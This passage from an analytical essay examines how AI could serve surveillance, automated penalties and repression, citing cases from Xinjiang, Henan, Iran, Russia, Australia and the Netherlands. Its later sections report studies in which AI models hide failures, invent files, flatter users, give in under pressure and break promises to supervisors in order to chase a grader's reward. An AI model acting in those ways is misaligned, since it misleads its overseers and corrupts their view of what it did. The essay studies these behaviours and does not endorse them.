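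These studies used police or health records rather than private conversations. Protest also differs from violence and suicide because anyone who wants a crowd has to tell people about it. A state that can read people's messages should be able to predict an organised march much better than doctors can predict a suicide, though perhaps not a riot that starts after a traffic accident.

### Learning from police choices

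The Chicago researchers chose to predict victims instead of offenders. Fewer than one in ten non-fatal shootings in the city led to an arrest, and arrests partly reflect whom the police choose to pursue. Illinois requires hospitals to report gunshot wounds, so the record of victims depends much less on police decisions. But Heller and colleagues note that their model misses future victims who have had little or no contact with the police.

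A security ministry has no equivalent record of people who were planning a protest. If it trains and tests an AI on records of the people its officers detained, a perfect score will show only that the AI reproduces the officers' decisions, including their mistakes. If the AI correctly cleared an innocent detainee, the test would count that as an error. Phone locations from past protests would make better training data, although they include passers-by and omit protesters who left their phones at home.

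The same problem makes very low error rates hard to verify. To be 95 per cent confident that a system wrongly flags fewer than one innocent person in 100,000, the ministry would have to test it on about 300,000 people known to be harmless and get no false alarms. Testers can do this with photographs of known faces, but they can't easily find 300,000 people whose intentions they know.

### Do false alarms hurt the ruler?

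A false alarm may do a ruler very little harm. If it only leads an AI to read a woman's messages more closely, she never finds out and has no new reason to be angry. People may also accept errors that seem minor. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) found that survey respondents were surprisingly willing to accept false positives in the mass screening of travellers. They might be less willing to accept errors that got them arrested at home.

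*Collective Action Under Repressive Conditions* (2025) reports that some studies link repression to more collective action, some to less and some to no change. *The Backlash Effect of State Coercion* (Castro, 2024) found that protest in Chile in 2019 increased along with arrests and beatings. The arrests and beatings may have provoked more protest, but police also make more arrests where protest is already growing. The study allows for delayed effects, but that may not fully separate the two explanations.

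Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, offers a way to reconcile the conflicting findings. In monthly data from Chechnya between 2000 and 2012, rebel violence rose with government violence at low and moderate levels but fell when government violence became extreme. Data from conflicts in 71 countries showed a similar pattern. He argues that civilians choose the safer side, so a government that hits enough rebel supporters can win even if it kills more innocent people than the rebels do.

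In his account, "violence is a substitute for information", so a government that knows who its opponents are needs less force. If three of every four rebel bullets hit a government supporter, but only one in four government bullets hits a rebel supporter, the government has to fire three times as many bullets to inflict equal losses. The study concerns armed conflict, so its levels of violence don't translate directly to peaceful protest. But if the pattern is similar, false alarms do the most harm to a ruler who represses enough to anger people but not enough to terrify them. That ruler would gain the most from more accurate AI.

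*Preventive Indiscriminate Repression*, a paper in The Journal of Politics by Emory University political scientist Jessica Sun, describes another way indiscriminate repression can deter opposition. When a government jails a businessman at random, somebody else may get his land or contracts. Such openings make ordinary economic life more attractive than opposition, even to people who hate what happened to him. This result comes from a mathematical model, so it is only weak evidence of how often people respond this way.

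### Why a ruler may accept many errors

Stalin accepted a very high rate of error in principle. According to the biography *Stalin*, he told a meeting in June 1937 that every citizen had a duty to report failings, adding, "Even if only 5 percent are true, it will still be worthwhile". He was talking about reports, not arrests, but the system in the table that wrongly flags 100 people per million would already meet his standard, since 9 per cent of the people it flags are real threats.

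Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2007), in *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, explain why this could be rational. In their model, enemies can overthrow a ruler if they exceed some share *t* of the population. Their actual share is *e*, and a share *q* of the people whom the secret police label as enemies really are enemies. To be safe, the ruler has to kill, jail or exile a share of the population equal to

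(*e* − *t*) / (*q* − *t*).

Suppose 10 per cent of people are the ruler's enemies, and he is safe once that share falls to 5 per cent. If the police label each person correctly 80 per cent of the time, then by the earlier formula only 31 per cent of the people labelled enemies really are. The ruler has to remove 19 per cent of the population to be safe, and more than two-thirds of his victims are innocent. If the police are right 99 per cent of the time, he has to remove just under 6 per cent, and one victim in 12 is innocent.

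The model leaves out the possibility that punishing innocent people creates new enemies. The same paper's history of Stalin's campaign against better-off peasants suggests this matters. In 1930 the secret police recorded 13,754 mass demonstrations, with 2.5 million participants. But the state defeated this backlash by sending in special forces and activists from the cities.

Officials' incentives added to the errors. The main order for the Great Terror of 1937 set quotas of 75,950 executions and 193,000 prison sentences, and invited regional offices to ask for more. Those offices eventually executed almost 387,000 people under the order. If a ministry gave a highly accurate AI such a quota, the AI would have to fill the list with the people who had the next-highest scores once it ran out of real enemies.

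More accurate AI could therefore increase the number of innocent victims, even as it reduced their share. In the model by Gregory and colleagues, better information makes repression more attractive compared with holding elections. In Sun's model, when targeted repression becomes easier, a regime may do best to increase indiscriminate repression too. Suppose a ruler with poor software arrests 1,000 people, 900 of them innocent. If better software cuts the innocent share to half, and this improvement leads him to arrest 3,000 people, 1,500 of them will be innocent.

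## What happens when penalties are issued without human review?

Under automated sanctioning, a fine, a travel ban or a frozen bank account can take effect without anyone looking at the case. A wrong flag then leads directly to a wrong penalty, and the victim is often the first to notice the mistake. An arrest, by contrast, requires at least one police officer, who may notice that he has come to the wrong house.

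### How much is left to people

In some systems an official studies each flagged case and decides what to do. In others an official approves the software's list in bulk. A system can also impose the penalty at once and involve an official only if the victim appeals, or never involve one.

Bulk approval can amount to almost no review. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems, including Lavender, which the Israeli military has used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. The military says analysts check every target against legal criteria, but investigative reports indicate that they spent about 20 seconds on each name and confirmed only that the target was male. At that speed, one analyst could approve 1,440 names in an eight-hour day. Lavender reportedly had an error rate of 10 per cent, and checking only the target's sex would miss nearly all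 of those errors.

### Who decided in Xinjiang?

Only some Chinese repression runs without people, despite its reputation. Platforms delete many posts before any reviewer sees them, but officials decided whom to detain when they used the policing platform in Xinjiang. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, a 2025 paper by Barez, Friend and colleagues, written mainly at Oxford, lists "no human in the loop" among four features shared by city-wide face recognition, social media takedowns and "pre-crime" dashboards, even though the Xinjiang platform is one of its examples.

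The Integrated Joint Operations Platform pools data from checkpoints, cameras, phones, electricity meters and home visits. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* draws on a security company's reverse engineering of the app officials use to access the platform. The app gives officers "investigative missions", such as finding out why someone has left her home district. The officer asks questions, fills in a form and records whether the person seems suspicious. Much of the selection of people to investigate appeared to rely on simple rules, such as checking when a car's driver isn't its registered owner. Human Rights Watch could examine only the app, so the central system may have used more sophisticated methods.

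A secret bulletin from June 2017, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published as *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2019), reports that in one week the platform gave officials in four southern prefectures the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". After checking them, officials sent 15,683 to the camps that the government calls training centres and detained 706 as criminal suspects. They put 2,096 under watch and listed 5,508 as people they couldn't detain for the time being. The remaining 419 are unaccounted for. China's government called the leaked documents fabricated, but experts whom ICIJ consulted judged them authentic.

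Hotan prefecture sent 75 per cent of the people the platform flagged there to camps, while Kezhou sent 28 per cent. The local totals add up to 200 more than the stated overall figure, so at least one of these figures is wrong, but an error of that size couldn't explain the gap between the prefectures. The platform may have flagged different sorts of people in each. Still, the gap suggests that local officials had real influence over who was sent.

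Giving officials a say did little to protect the innocent. The bulletin lists six problems that officials had while checking names, including people who had moved away, people using a dead person's papers, and students and public officials who were "difficult to handle". All six concern people the police had trouble finding, identifying or dealing with, and none concerns harmless people being sent to a camp.

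Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed another leaked list, of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. It concluded that police and other administrative officials alone decided whom to detain, with no apparent role for prosecutors or courts. A woman it calls Ms. T was sent to a camp because the platform had flagged four calls from a foreign number, which belonged to her sister.

An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that arrest quotas led his colleagues to pick up drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours, and accuse them of extremism. Later, they were so worn out by the number of checks that they asked leading questions. If the system had lost track of a villager, they asked whether he had been working in the fields, and when he said yes they recorded that all was well. A few officials went much further. Wang Yongzhi, the party secretary of Yarkand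 county, freed thousands of detainees and was punished for it, according to leaked documents reported by Quartz.

Sania and her co-authors, one of whom also led the 2025 Oxford paper, write that simple rules rather than machine-learning predictions determined detentions. Across their six cases, they find that human safeguards often existed but users ignored them. James Mulvenon, an expert on Chinese government documents, went too far when he told ICIJ that the platform substitutes AI for human judgment, although officials were under heavy pressure to act on its flags.

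A capable AI in the officials' place could have investigated all 24,412 people properly. It would not have grown tired, so villagers who were let off after a leading question would have lost that protection. Its orders would have determined whether it detained fewer people. If ordered to detain anyone with foreign contacts, it would have detained Ms. T.

China's social credit system also leads people to believe that machines hand out punishment there. Lin Jianxing, a legal scholar at Sichuan University, describes the system as a patchwork of local and departmental schemes in a study summarised in IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026). Only a limited number of cities rate their residents' behaviour. Lin adds that a rating can affect how hospitals, lenders and welfare offices treat people, even if it doesn't appear to change their legal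 rights. That could make a bad rating hard to appeal, because there may be no formal penalty to challenge.

### Red codes in Henan

In Henan province in 2022, machines enforced a penalty on victims whom people had chosen. During the pandemic, an app gave everyone in China a green, yellow or red health code. A red code was supposed to mean infection or close contact with an infected person, and it barred the holder from public transport and most public places. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* notes that even in normal use, the system sent people into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal.

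In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. Depositors began travelling to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest, and in June many found that their health codes had turned red. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that investigators later found that two city officials, Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, had ordered this and three others had carried it out. The officials gave red codes to 1,317 depositors, 871 of whom were outside the province.

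The city would have needed help from police all over China to stop those people by older methods. The app let five people do it from their offices, because the decision took effect at every ticket gate and shop door that checked codes. This power did not depend on intelligent software, so more capable AI would not remove it.

The victims' health codes soon turned green again. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* quotes a depositor whose whole household's codes turned red on 14 June and green again the same day, after heavy media coverage. Of the five officials punished, Feng lost his posts, Zhang was demoted and the other three received demerits. These penalties were disciplinary, and the announcement did not explain how the officials had obtained the banks' customer details.

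Three weeks later it happened again. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that depositors in several provinces woke up to red codes. One depositor said about 400 of them were planning to go to Zhengzhou that day. A woman in Shandong called the city's hotline, and her code turned green within minutes. The city blamed technical issues during a system upgrade, which may have been true, but the depositors had no way to check. Officials who control an automatic system can pass off a deliberate penalty as a fault, and after a scandal the public may mistake a real fault for a deliberate penalty.

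### A million text messages in Iran

Iran has used automation against a much larger group. In 2023, after protests over Mahsa Amini's death in police custody, police began using traffic cameras to find women driving without a headscarf and texting warnings to the cars' registered owners. Amnesty International's *Iran* gives the government's figures for the two months to 14 June 2023. Police sent almost a million warnings and 133,174 orders to take a car off the road for a set period. They confiscated 2,000 cars and referred more than 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts.

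For every 1,000 warnings, there were about 133 orders to stop driving, four court referrals and two confiscated cars. Software can send a warning for almost nothing, but confiscating a car takes a tow truck, a driver and somewhere to park it, and a court case needs a judge. The state automated its warnings far more than its punishments. Even so, the number of seized cars had reached tens of thousands by 2025, according to Alliance of Iranian Women's *With hijab warnings via text, Iran expands digital surveillance on women* (2025).

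The same article reports that many male owners received warnings for days when no woman had been in their car. Better image recognition might prevent some of these mistakes, but not mistakes in reports made by people. UN investigators examined an app called Nazer, through which users report a car's number plate with the place and time of the alleged offence. National Herald's *Iran using surveillance to target women violating headscarf law* reports that this triggers a real-time text to the owner and that the app is open to the public, while Iran International reports that only police and vetted individuals can use it. Either way, a user who mistypes one digit accuses the wrong owner, and an AI given only the plate number can't detect the error.

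The authorities also began texting women about what they wore on the street. NIAC's *SMS Hijab Policing Escalates in Iran* describes warnings from the Headquarters for Promoting Virtue and Preventing Vice, which would not explain how it had obtained people's phone numbers. An official in Fars province said that the police and other agencies had approved the campaign at a closed meeting, so people had made the policy even if nobody reviewed the individual messages.

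Iranian women kept defying the mandatory hijab rule. Parliament passed a law with long prison terms, heavy fines and travel bans, but the Supreme National Security Council suspended it for fear of unrest, according to RFE/RL's *Iran's Streets 'Transformed' As More Women Shun The Mandatory Hijab*. A journalist told the Stimson Center, an American think tank, that the authorities were hesitant to make mass arrests because "there are just too many of them."

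By October 2025 the state had shifted its enforcement to businesses. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Iran's New Tactics to Crush Mandatory Hijab Resistance* (2025) describes undercover agents, closures and prosecutions of owners who served unveiled women. There are far fewer cafés than women, and owners who may lose their living have a strong reason to police their customers. In late December the German broadcaster DW reported in *Iranian women unveiled* (2025) that the warning texts had stopped and that women were walking around Tehran unveiled.

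Protests over the cost of living began on 28 December and grew into what DW calls the country's largest uprising since 1979. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), security forces put it down with massacres on 8 and 9 January 2026 and reportedly arrested tens of thousands of people. The uprising had another immediate cause, so it doesn't prove that automatic penalties provoke revolt. But the cameras and texts had already failed to keep headscarves on, and the regime relied on gunfire to survive. The Times of Israel's *As some hijabs come off in Iran and enforcement eases* (2026) reports that women in Tehran still went unveiled that spring, though courts continued to summon women and officials continued to close cafés.

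### Russia's draft register

Russia has gone further in removing people from the decision, at least on paper. Under a law that Vladimir Putin signed in April 2023, a military summons counts as served once it has been in an electronic register for seven days, whether or not the man has seen it. He is barred from leaving the country as soon as the summons appears. If he still hasn't reported 20 days after he was due, he can also lose the right to drive, to register a car or a home, and to take out a loan. The government designed the register to apply these restrictions automatically, using data from other state bodies. Trials of the register began in three regions in autumn 2024, after repeated delays.

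By 2022, the Moscow metro's face-recognition system had led to the detention of 141 people for taking part in protests, according to reports cited by Sania and colleagues. Police had to go and detain each of them, whereas the draft register could bar 141,000 men from leaving the country without any police involvement.

A register built from many other databases is likely to contain mistakes. For example, it may be missing a man's medical exemption. If he is penalized as a result, the restrictions end when he reports to the enlistment office, which is what the state wanted him to do. A mistaken penalty may therefore do the army no harm, and the officials who run the register have little reason to look for errors.

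### How Australia and the Netherlands found out

The best-documented cases of wrong penalties on a large scale come from democracies, because their institutions eventually forced the release of records. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the income welfare recipients had reported to the benefits agency with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Staff had previously investigated differences themselves, often by contacting the employer. Under Robodebt, software sent letters to recipients, who had to prove that they owed nothing.

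If she couldn't, the software spread her annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging assigned her A$500 of income in every fortnight, so she appeared to have falsely reported no income 13 times and to owe money back.

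The government used this averaging formula to claim at least A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people. A royal commission found in 2023 that departmental lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. Smarter software would not have helped, because the formula worked as its designers intended and officials went ahead even though they knew what was wrong with it.

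Stopping the scheme took years. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled against the method in individual cases. The tribunal did not publish those rulings, and the government did not challenge them but kept using the method on everyone else. Volunteers collected victims' stories online, journalists investigated, and senators held hearings. In November 2019 the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court, which declared the applicant's debt unlawful. Refunds and a class action followed, and the royal commission then made officials and former ministers explain their actions in public.

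The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents who claimed childcare benefit as fraudsters. Many were from immigrant families. The authority often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small mistake, such as a missing signature, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 a self-learning model scored applications for risk, based partly on whether the applicant was Dutch. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but they weren't shown the reasons for those scores. The harshest part of the system, the demand for full repayment, came from officials' reading of the law.

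The Dutch courts were part of the problem for years, because the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. A lawyer for some of the parents, two members of parliament, and reporters from the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL kept pursuing the matter. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

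Amsterdam later built a welfare-fraud model called SlimmeCheck and tested it for bias before relying on it. According to Sania and colleagues, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and the city abandoned it after a series of audits. It was the only one of the six systems they studied that officials formally dismantled.

### Who does this work in an autocracy?

Courts, reporters and opposition politicians did different jobs in these scandals. Reporters and campaigners compared separate cases and showed that what each victim took for a personal misfortune was the result of a rule. Parliament could demand internal documents. A court could declare the rule unlawful for everyone, even though the government wanted to keep it.

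Autocracies have partial substitutes for courts. In Henan, news coverage and online anger worked faster than any Australian court, and even the *People's Daily*, the party's own newspaper, called for harsher punishment after the second round of red codes. It helped that the culprits were municipal officials, because party leaders can disown a city official and look like defenders of the public while learning something about how he runs his city.

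No such help was available in Xinjiang, where the policy came from the top. Outsiders know about the platform because insiders leaked documents at great risk and organisations abroad published them. Wang Yongzhi acted as a judge might have done, and the party publicly punished him as a warning to others. Iran's security council suspended a harsh law in response to the number of women who disobeyed, not to mistakes in individual cases. Someone wrongly warned about a day when his car was empty had no comparable influence.

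An autocracy is likely to correct errors that embarrass junior officials and leave alone those that come from a leader's orders. This limit on error correction comes from incentives, so it should carry over to transformative AI while the ruler remains in charge.

### When one rule is wrong

Suppose a state issues a million automatic penalties a month and one in 100 is mistaken. It then wrongly punishes 10,000 people a month. If 50,000 people appeal, rightly or wrongly, and each appeal takes an hour, the state needs about 330 full-time reviewers. With ten times as many penalties, it would need 3,300. Robodebt had a similar problem when its caseload rose from roughly 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, because the scheme saved money only if staff didn't have to look at most cases.

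The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. If 1,000 officials each decide 1,000 cases a month and err independently in about 1% of them, the monthly total will nearly always be between 9,800 and 10,200, and the victims will have little in common. If one program instead decides every case by a rule that works perfectly in 99 months out of 100 and fails completely in the other, the average is still 10,000 errors a month. But there are none for years, and then a million in one month. If half the victims appeal, the 330 reviewers will need ten months to hear them.

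Real rules are not quite this neat, but victims of a shared error have the same complaint at the same time, which makes it easier for them to find one another. The Henan depositors compared codes in chat groups they already had about their frozen savings. If people wait to see how many others are angry before they act, as in Kuran's account of revolt, wrongly penalizing a whole city in one night is more dangerous to the regime than wrongly penalizing the same number of people over ten years.

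Central control can also make errors faster to correct. A programmer can fix a rule for everyone in an afternoon, while retraining 1,000 prejudiced officials takes a long time. The harm from a shared error depends on how soon someone with the power to change the rule learns of the error and wants to fix it.

### An AI that hears appeals

AI that could do a caseworker's job would end the shortage of reviewers. It could hear all 500,000 appeals in the bad month, check payslips, call employers and answer each person in their own language. It might also be needed to keep up with demand, because people will appeal more often when chatbots can write their appeals. But like a second check on a police flag, it would need new evidence to avoid repeating the first system's mistakes.

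An AI appeal system could correct factual mistakes more easily than unjust rules. An Iranian owner whose car was empty has a factual complaint, which an AI with the camera footage could settle in seconds. The Australian student's complaint is also about the rule. An appeal system that accepted her payslips could cancel her debt, but it would have to rule against the government to stop the averaging of everyone else's income. Even a perfectly accurate appeal would have confirmed Ms. T's detention, because she had received the four calls and the authorities did treat foreign contacts as suspicious.

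A ruler would have good reasons to want such a system for everyday matters. Appeals against wrong tax bills would be fairly frank, like the letters of complaint in communist Bulgaria, and he would learn from them where his rules produce wrong results and which local officials abuse them. An honest AI in Henan would have found no infection in any of the 1,317 cases and could have reported who had changed the codes. Party leaders in Beijing might have welcomed such a report. The officials in Zhengzhou would have wanted the power to switch the AI off, and so might Beijing if the protesters had been marching on the capital.

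The ruler would have less use for fair appeals in political cases. Samantha Hoffman, then an analyst at ASPI, told ICIJ that the apparent randomness of investigations in Xinjiang was part of how state terror works, because people never know when they are safe. Appeals with published reasons would let people know when they are safe, and would also create a record of the ruler's own unlawful orders. The likely compromise resembles China's current system, where citizens can sue government bodies over many ordinary decisions but courts often refuse politically sensitive cases. AI could make the handling of ordinary cases much faster and fairer without changing how political cases are treated.

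### Punishing only the guilty

Would a regime be more stable if its automatic penalties never hit the wrong person? There is a good argument that it would. Let *s* be the chance that someone who disobeys is punished, *f* the chance that someone who obeys is punished by mistake, *P* the harm the penalty does her and *B* what she gains from disobeying. If fear of punishment is all that holds her back, she obeys when

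(*s* − *f*)*P* > *B*.

Suppose a citizen values avoiding the penalty at 10 and joining a protest at 2.5. If the state punishes 30 per cent of protesters but also mistakenly punishes 10 per cent of people who stay at home, protesting raises her expected punishment by only 2, so she goes. If the mistakes stop, protesting raises it by 3, so she stays at home. Ending the mistakes therefore deters her even though fewer people are punished, and it gives people who obey one less reason to hate the state.

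Issuing penalties without human review works best when few people want to break the rule. If all of Iran's million warnings had been correct, the state would still have threatened about as many people, and they would have been just as angry about the law itself. More accurate cameras would only have made the list of offenders more complete. The journalist's remark that there were too many women to arrest was about the number of women breaking the law, not about mistaken warnings.

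Complete enforcement also removes the discretion that officials use to keep the peace. Police can ignore a loose headscarf in a rich part of Tehran and enforce the rule in Mashhad without anyone announcing that the law has changed. If penalties are automatic, someone has to write the exception into the system, and a leak would show everyone where the state had given way. The ruler could instead keep the exceptions vague and let an AI judge each case as police do. But women would then have to guess at the rule again, and punishing only the guilty would lose some of its deterrent value.

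Some political offences are too vague for an AI to judge accurately. The reasons for detention on the Aksu list include being "generally untrustworthy", having "unstable thoughts" and having been born after the 1980s. Software can check a birth date, but it can't accurately identify untrustworthy people until someone defines the term, and an official with a quota to fill has good reason not to define it.

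## Would AI that runs a security agency tell the ruler the truth?

An official may mislead his superiors to fill a quota, beat a rival or protect a friend. AI that did his job would have none of these motives, so a ruler might hope that replacing officials with AI would get him honest reports.

### The case for an honest agency

In a human security agency, a village policeman's report of trouble might have to pass through five offices before it reaches the ruler. If each office has a 70 per cent chance of passing it on without softening it, the report arrives intact about 17 per cent of the time. An AI that chose whom to watch, read the files and wrote the ruler's morning briefing could read the policeman's own words, bypassing all five offices. It would also have no promotion to win and no old colleagues in the county government, so the favouritism that Pan and Chen found in J Prefecture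 should disappear.

A ruler could also check on AI in ways that don't work on people. He could give the same files to ten copies that can't communicate, wipe a copy's memory and ask it again, or add a made-up riot to one district's records and see whether it appears in the briefing.

Some measurements support this optimism. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine leading models misrepresented what had happened while they worked on tasks in fields such as medicine, finance and aviation safety. Under ordinary instructions, OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Sol did so in only about 2 per cent of tasks. Provincial governors may mislead a ruler more often than that.

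### People at both ends

An AI that runs a security agency would still depend on people to install microphones and enter complaints. A police chief who can no longer edit the briefing has more reason to distort the data behind it. He can point a camera at a quiet street, log a strike as a traffic jam or let a sensor's battery run down. A capable AI might detect that one factory's camera fails whenever wages are late, but it couldn't find that pattern if the chief never installed a camera there. Replacing the chief would help, but the state also gets information from teachers, doctors and factory managers, who don't work for the agency.

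People would also set the AI's targets. If a minister orders a 10 per cent cut in protests and judges success by the AI's own count, the AI can meet the target by recording marches as "gatherings". Even without a career to protect, it could do this if its training or instructions led it to aim for a lower count.

Even the layout of a briefing can lead to false reports. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that broken tools or missing information made impossible to complete as asked. Nobody encouraged the models to lie. When they couldn't open a file they had to read, they failed to mention it 62.5 per cent of the time on average. When the task was to download and analyse a document that didn't exist, they made up a file and passed it off as the download in 45 per cent of cases. One model noted in its log that it had found no dose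 for a drug, then picked a number and gave a plausible explanation for it.

Many of the tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one of several options. When the researchers dropped this requirement, one DeepSeek model's rate of unreported failures fell from 87.5 to 47.5 per cent. A ruler's dashboard that must show every district as green or red is also a fixed format, and an AI filling it in might well mark a district green when the sensors there had failed.

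Developers can reduce this kind of deception. GPT-5, which OpenAI had specifically trained against it, never passed off an invented file as real in the test with the non-existent document. Telling models to report problems and not to guess also helped, but did not end the behaviour in any of the three models Guo and colleagues tried it on.

### What pressure does

But a security ministry rarely gives ordinary instructions. Xu and colleagues wrote two versions of each of their 1,532 tasks, with the same facts and tools. The second version added a reason or an opportunity to deceive, such as a warning that missing a deadline could get the AI replaced, or a department's demand that a review keep its original conclusion.

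All nine models deceived more often in the second version. On long tasks, the rate rose from 1.5 to 48 per cent for GPT 5.6-Sol, from 3 to almost 100 per cent for Grok 4.5, and from 58 to 83 per cent for Claude Opus 5. Good behaviour under calm conditions was therefore a poor guide to behaviour under pressure. The researchers designed the second versions to bring out deception, so the rates don't show how often it happens in normal use. But a police ministry that had arrested the wrong man might make the same demand to keep the original conclusion.

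### Trained to please

Language models also tend towards sycophancy, which means telling users what they seem to want to hear. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures it in several ways, including how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, echoes the user's opinions or protects the user's self-image. All of these behaviours would be dangerous in an adviser to a dictator. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which simply asking "are you sure?" made ten models change their answers 46 per cent of the time on average, though some of those changes may have been corrections. A ruler who hears that 40 per cent of a city opposes him is very likely to ask that question.

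The same paper cites research that traces such reversals to training that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones. That explanation is disputed, as the title of *Don't Blame The Preferences* suggests. If it is right, it would matter a great deal who rated the answers of a security ministry's AI. The raters would probably be officials, who would be taking a risk if they gave top marks to a report criticising the ruler. The AI could then learn to be as cautious as the people it was meant to replace.

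Sycophantic advice can still be useful. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some of them then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than similar people who hadn't used the chatbot. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot also made people more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann think users learned something from the facts in the advice and allowed for the flattery.

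A ruler could do this too if the flattery were predictable. If his AI always understated opposition by a quarter, he could read a reported 30 per cent as 40. He couldn't correct the figure if the AI understated opposition more on days when he seemed angry.

Companies may also have a commercial reason to limit their AI's flattery, which a ministry would lack. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic, people found it less useful and enjoyed it less. Replies from 102 other models showed no trend towards more sycophancy over time. But nobody had to fear the participants' displeasure. An engineer whose AI has annoyed a dictator has good reason to make it more flattering, even if its advice gets worse.

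### Working for the grader

Training can also teach a model to aim for a high score rather than what its developers want. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows their intentions behaves the same as one that aims for a high score.

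Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, a grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and company leaders insisted on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and choose between keeping that promise and finishing a programming task.

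| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Further training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports. OpenAI never released these versions, and safety training might have reduced the effect. But a security ministry that trained its own AI would have to do its own safety training.

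A score-chasing AI would still be honest when it expected honesty to score well, and that depends on what the graders can check. Say a true warning of unrest earns ten points if an inspection confirms it, but only two if nobody checks, because graders dislike bad news. A false all-clear earns eight points if nobody checks and none if an inspection exposes it. If inspectors check a share *v* of reports, the true warning scores better on average when

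10*v* + 2(1 − *v*) > 8(1 − *v*),

which means they have to check more than three reports in eight.

Inspectors can check whether a factory has paid its workers, but not how many people secretly hate the ruler. An AI agency might therefore report accurately on wages and burglaries while gradually overestimating his popularity more and more. Xu and colleagues' results offer some support for this. Under pressure, deception was generally less common in programming tasks, where a test can show whether the code works, than in medical, legal and financial ones. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were exceptions, deceiving more often in programming under those conditions than when reporting the results of other tools.

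### Facts the public may not know

Chinese developers also train models to withhold facts on purpose. Ryan and colleagues report that under a national standard issued in 2025, a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of test questions on forbidden subjects and fewer than 5 per cent of those on permitted ones. A companion set of test questions treats "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as forbidden, though a police analyst trying to work out what protesters will do next week needs a good answer to it.

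To see what such rules do in practice, Ryan and colleagues asked Chinese and American models to describe about 200 pictures, most of them on sensitive subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre. Alibaba's Qwen3 VL responded to fewer than 30 per cent of the prompts with sensitive pictures when accessed through Alibaba's own international service. The same model hosted by an American company responded to 98 per cent in English, 80 per cent in simplified Chinese (used on the mainland) and 65 per cent in traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong). GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, refused most sensitive pictures on Zhipu's own service but almost none on an American host.

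GLM's refusals therefore seem to come from a filter outside the model, which a security agency could leave out. Some of Qwen's refusals remained on the American host, so those are probably part of the model. An agency would have to retrain the model to remove them.

Alibaba's filter also blocked some pictures unrelated to China. In a control group of pictures, mostly of foreign protests such as Black Lives Matter marches, the model responded to 85 per cent of prompts on Alibaba's service and all of them on the American host. Police who used the filtered service to look for protests would miss some, because the filter blocks some pictures for showing a protest.

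Slanted answers may do more harm than refusals because an official is less likely to notice them. The researchers showed Qwen a graph of infant mortality in China that covered the Great Leap Forward. Its English answer blamed policy decisions such as forced collectivisation and unrealistic production quotas, but its answer in simplified Chinese stressed famine and medical shortages. An official who asked in Chinese about a crisis in his own province might learn about the shortages without learning which policy had caused them.

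Tests of five Chinese chatbots provide further evidence that filters hide franker answers. In March 2025, for *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues asked each chatbot 80 sensitive questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and recorded the data sent between the service and the user's browser. Filters stopped some questions before the model could answer. In other cases, the model wrote an answer and a filter then withdrew it. When the researchers asked who led China, Qwen's service sent their computer a correct answer naming Xi Jinping, then replaced it on the screen with a content warning. The answers that DeepSeek and Qwen withdrew were on average almost as long as their ordinary ones.

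Officials with direct access to these models could read the answers the public can't. They would still have to watch for slant, because even a complete answer can omit as much as Qwen's Chinese account of the infant deaths did.

### A frank model for insiders

A state could keep an uncensored model for officials, much as communist governments produced internal journalism for them. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so the government could still use less censored models internally.

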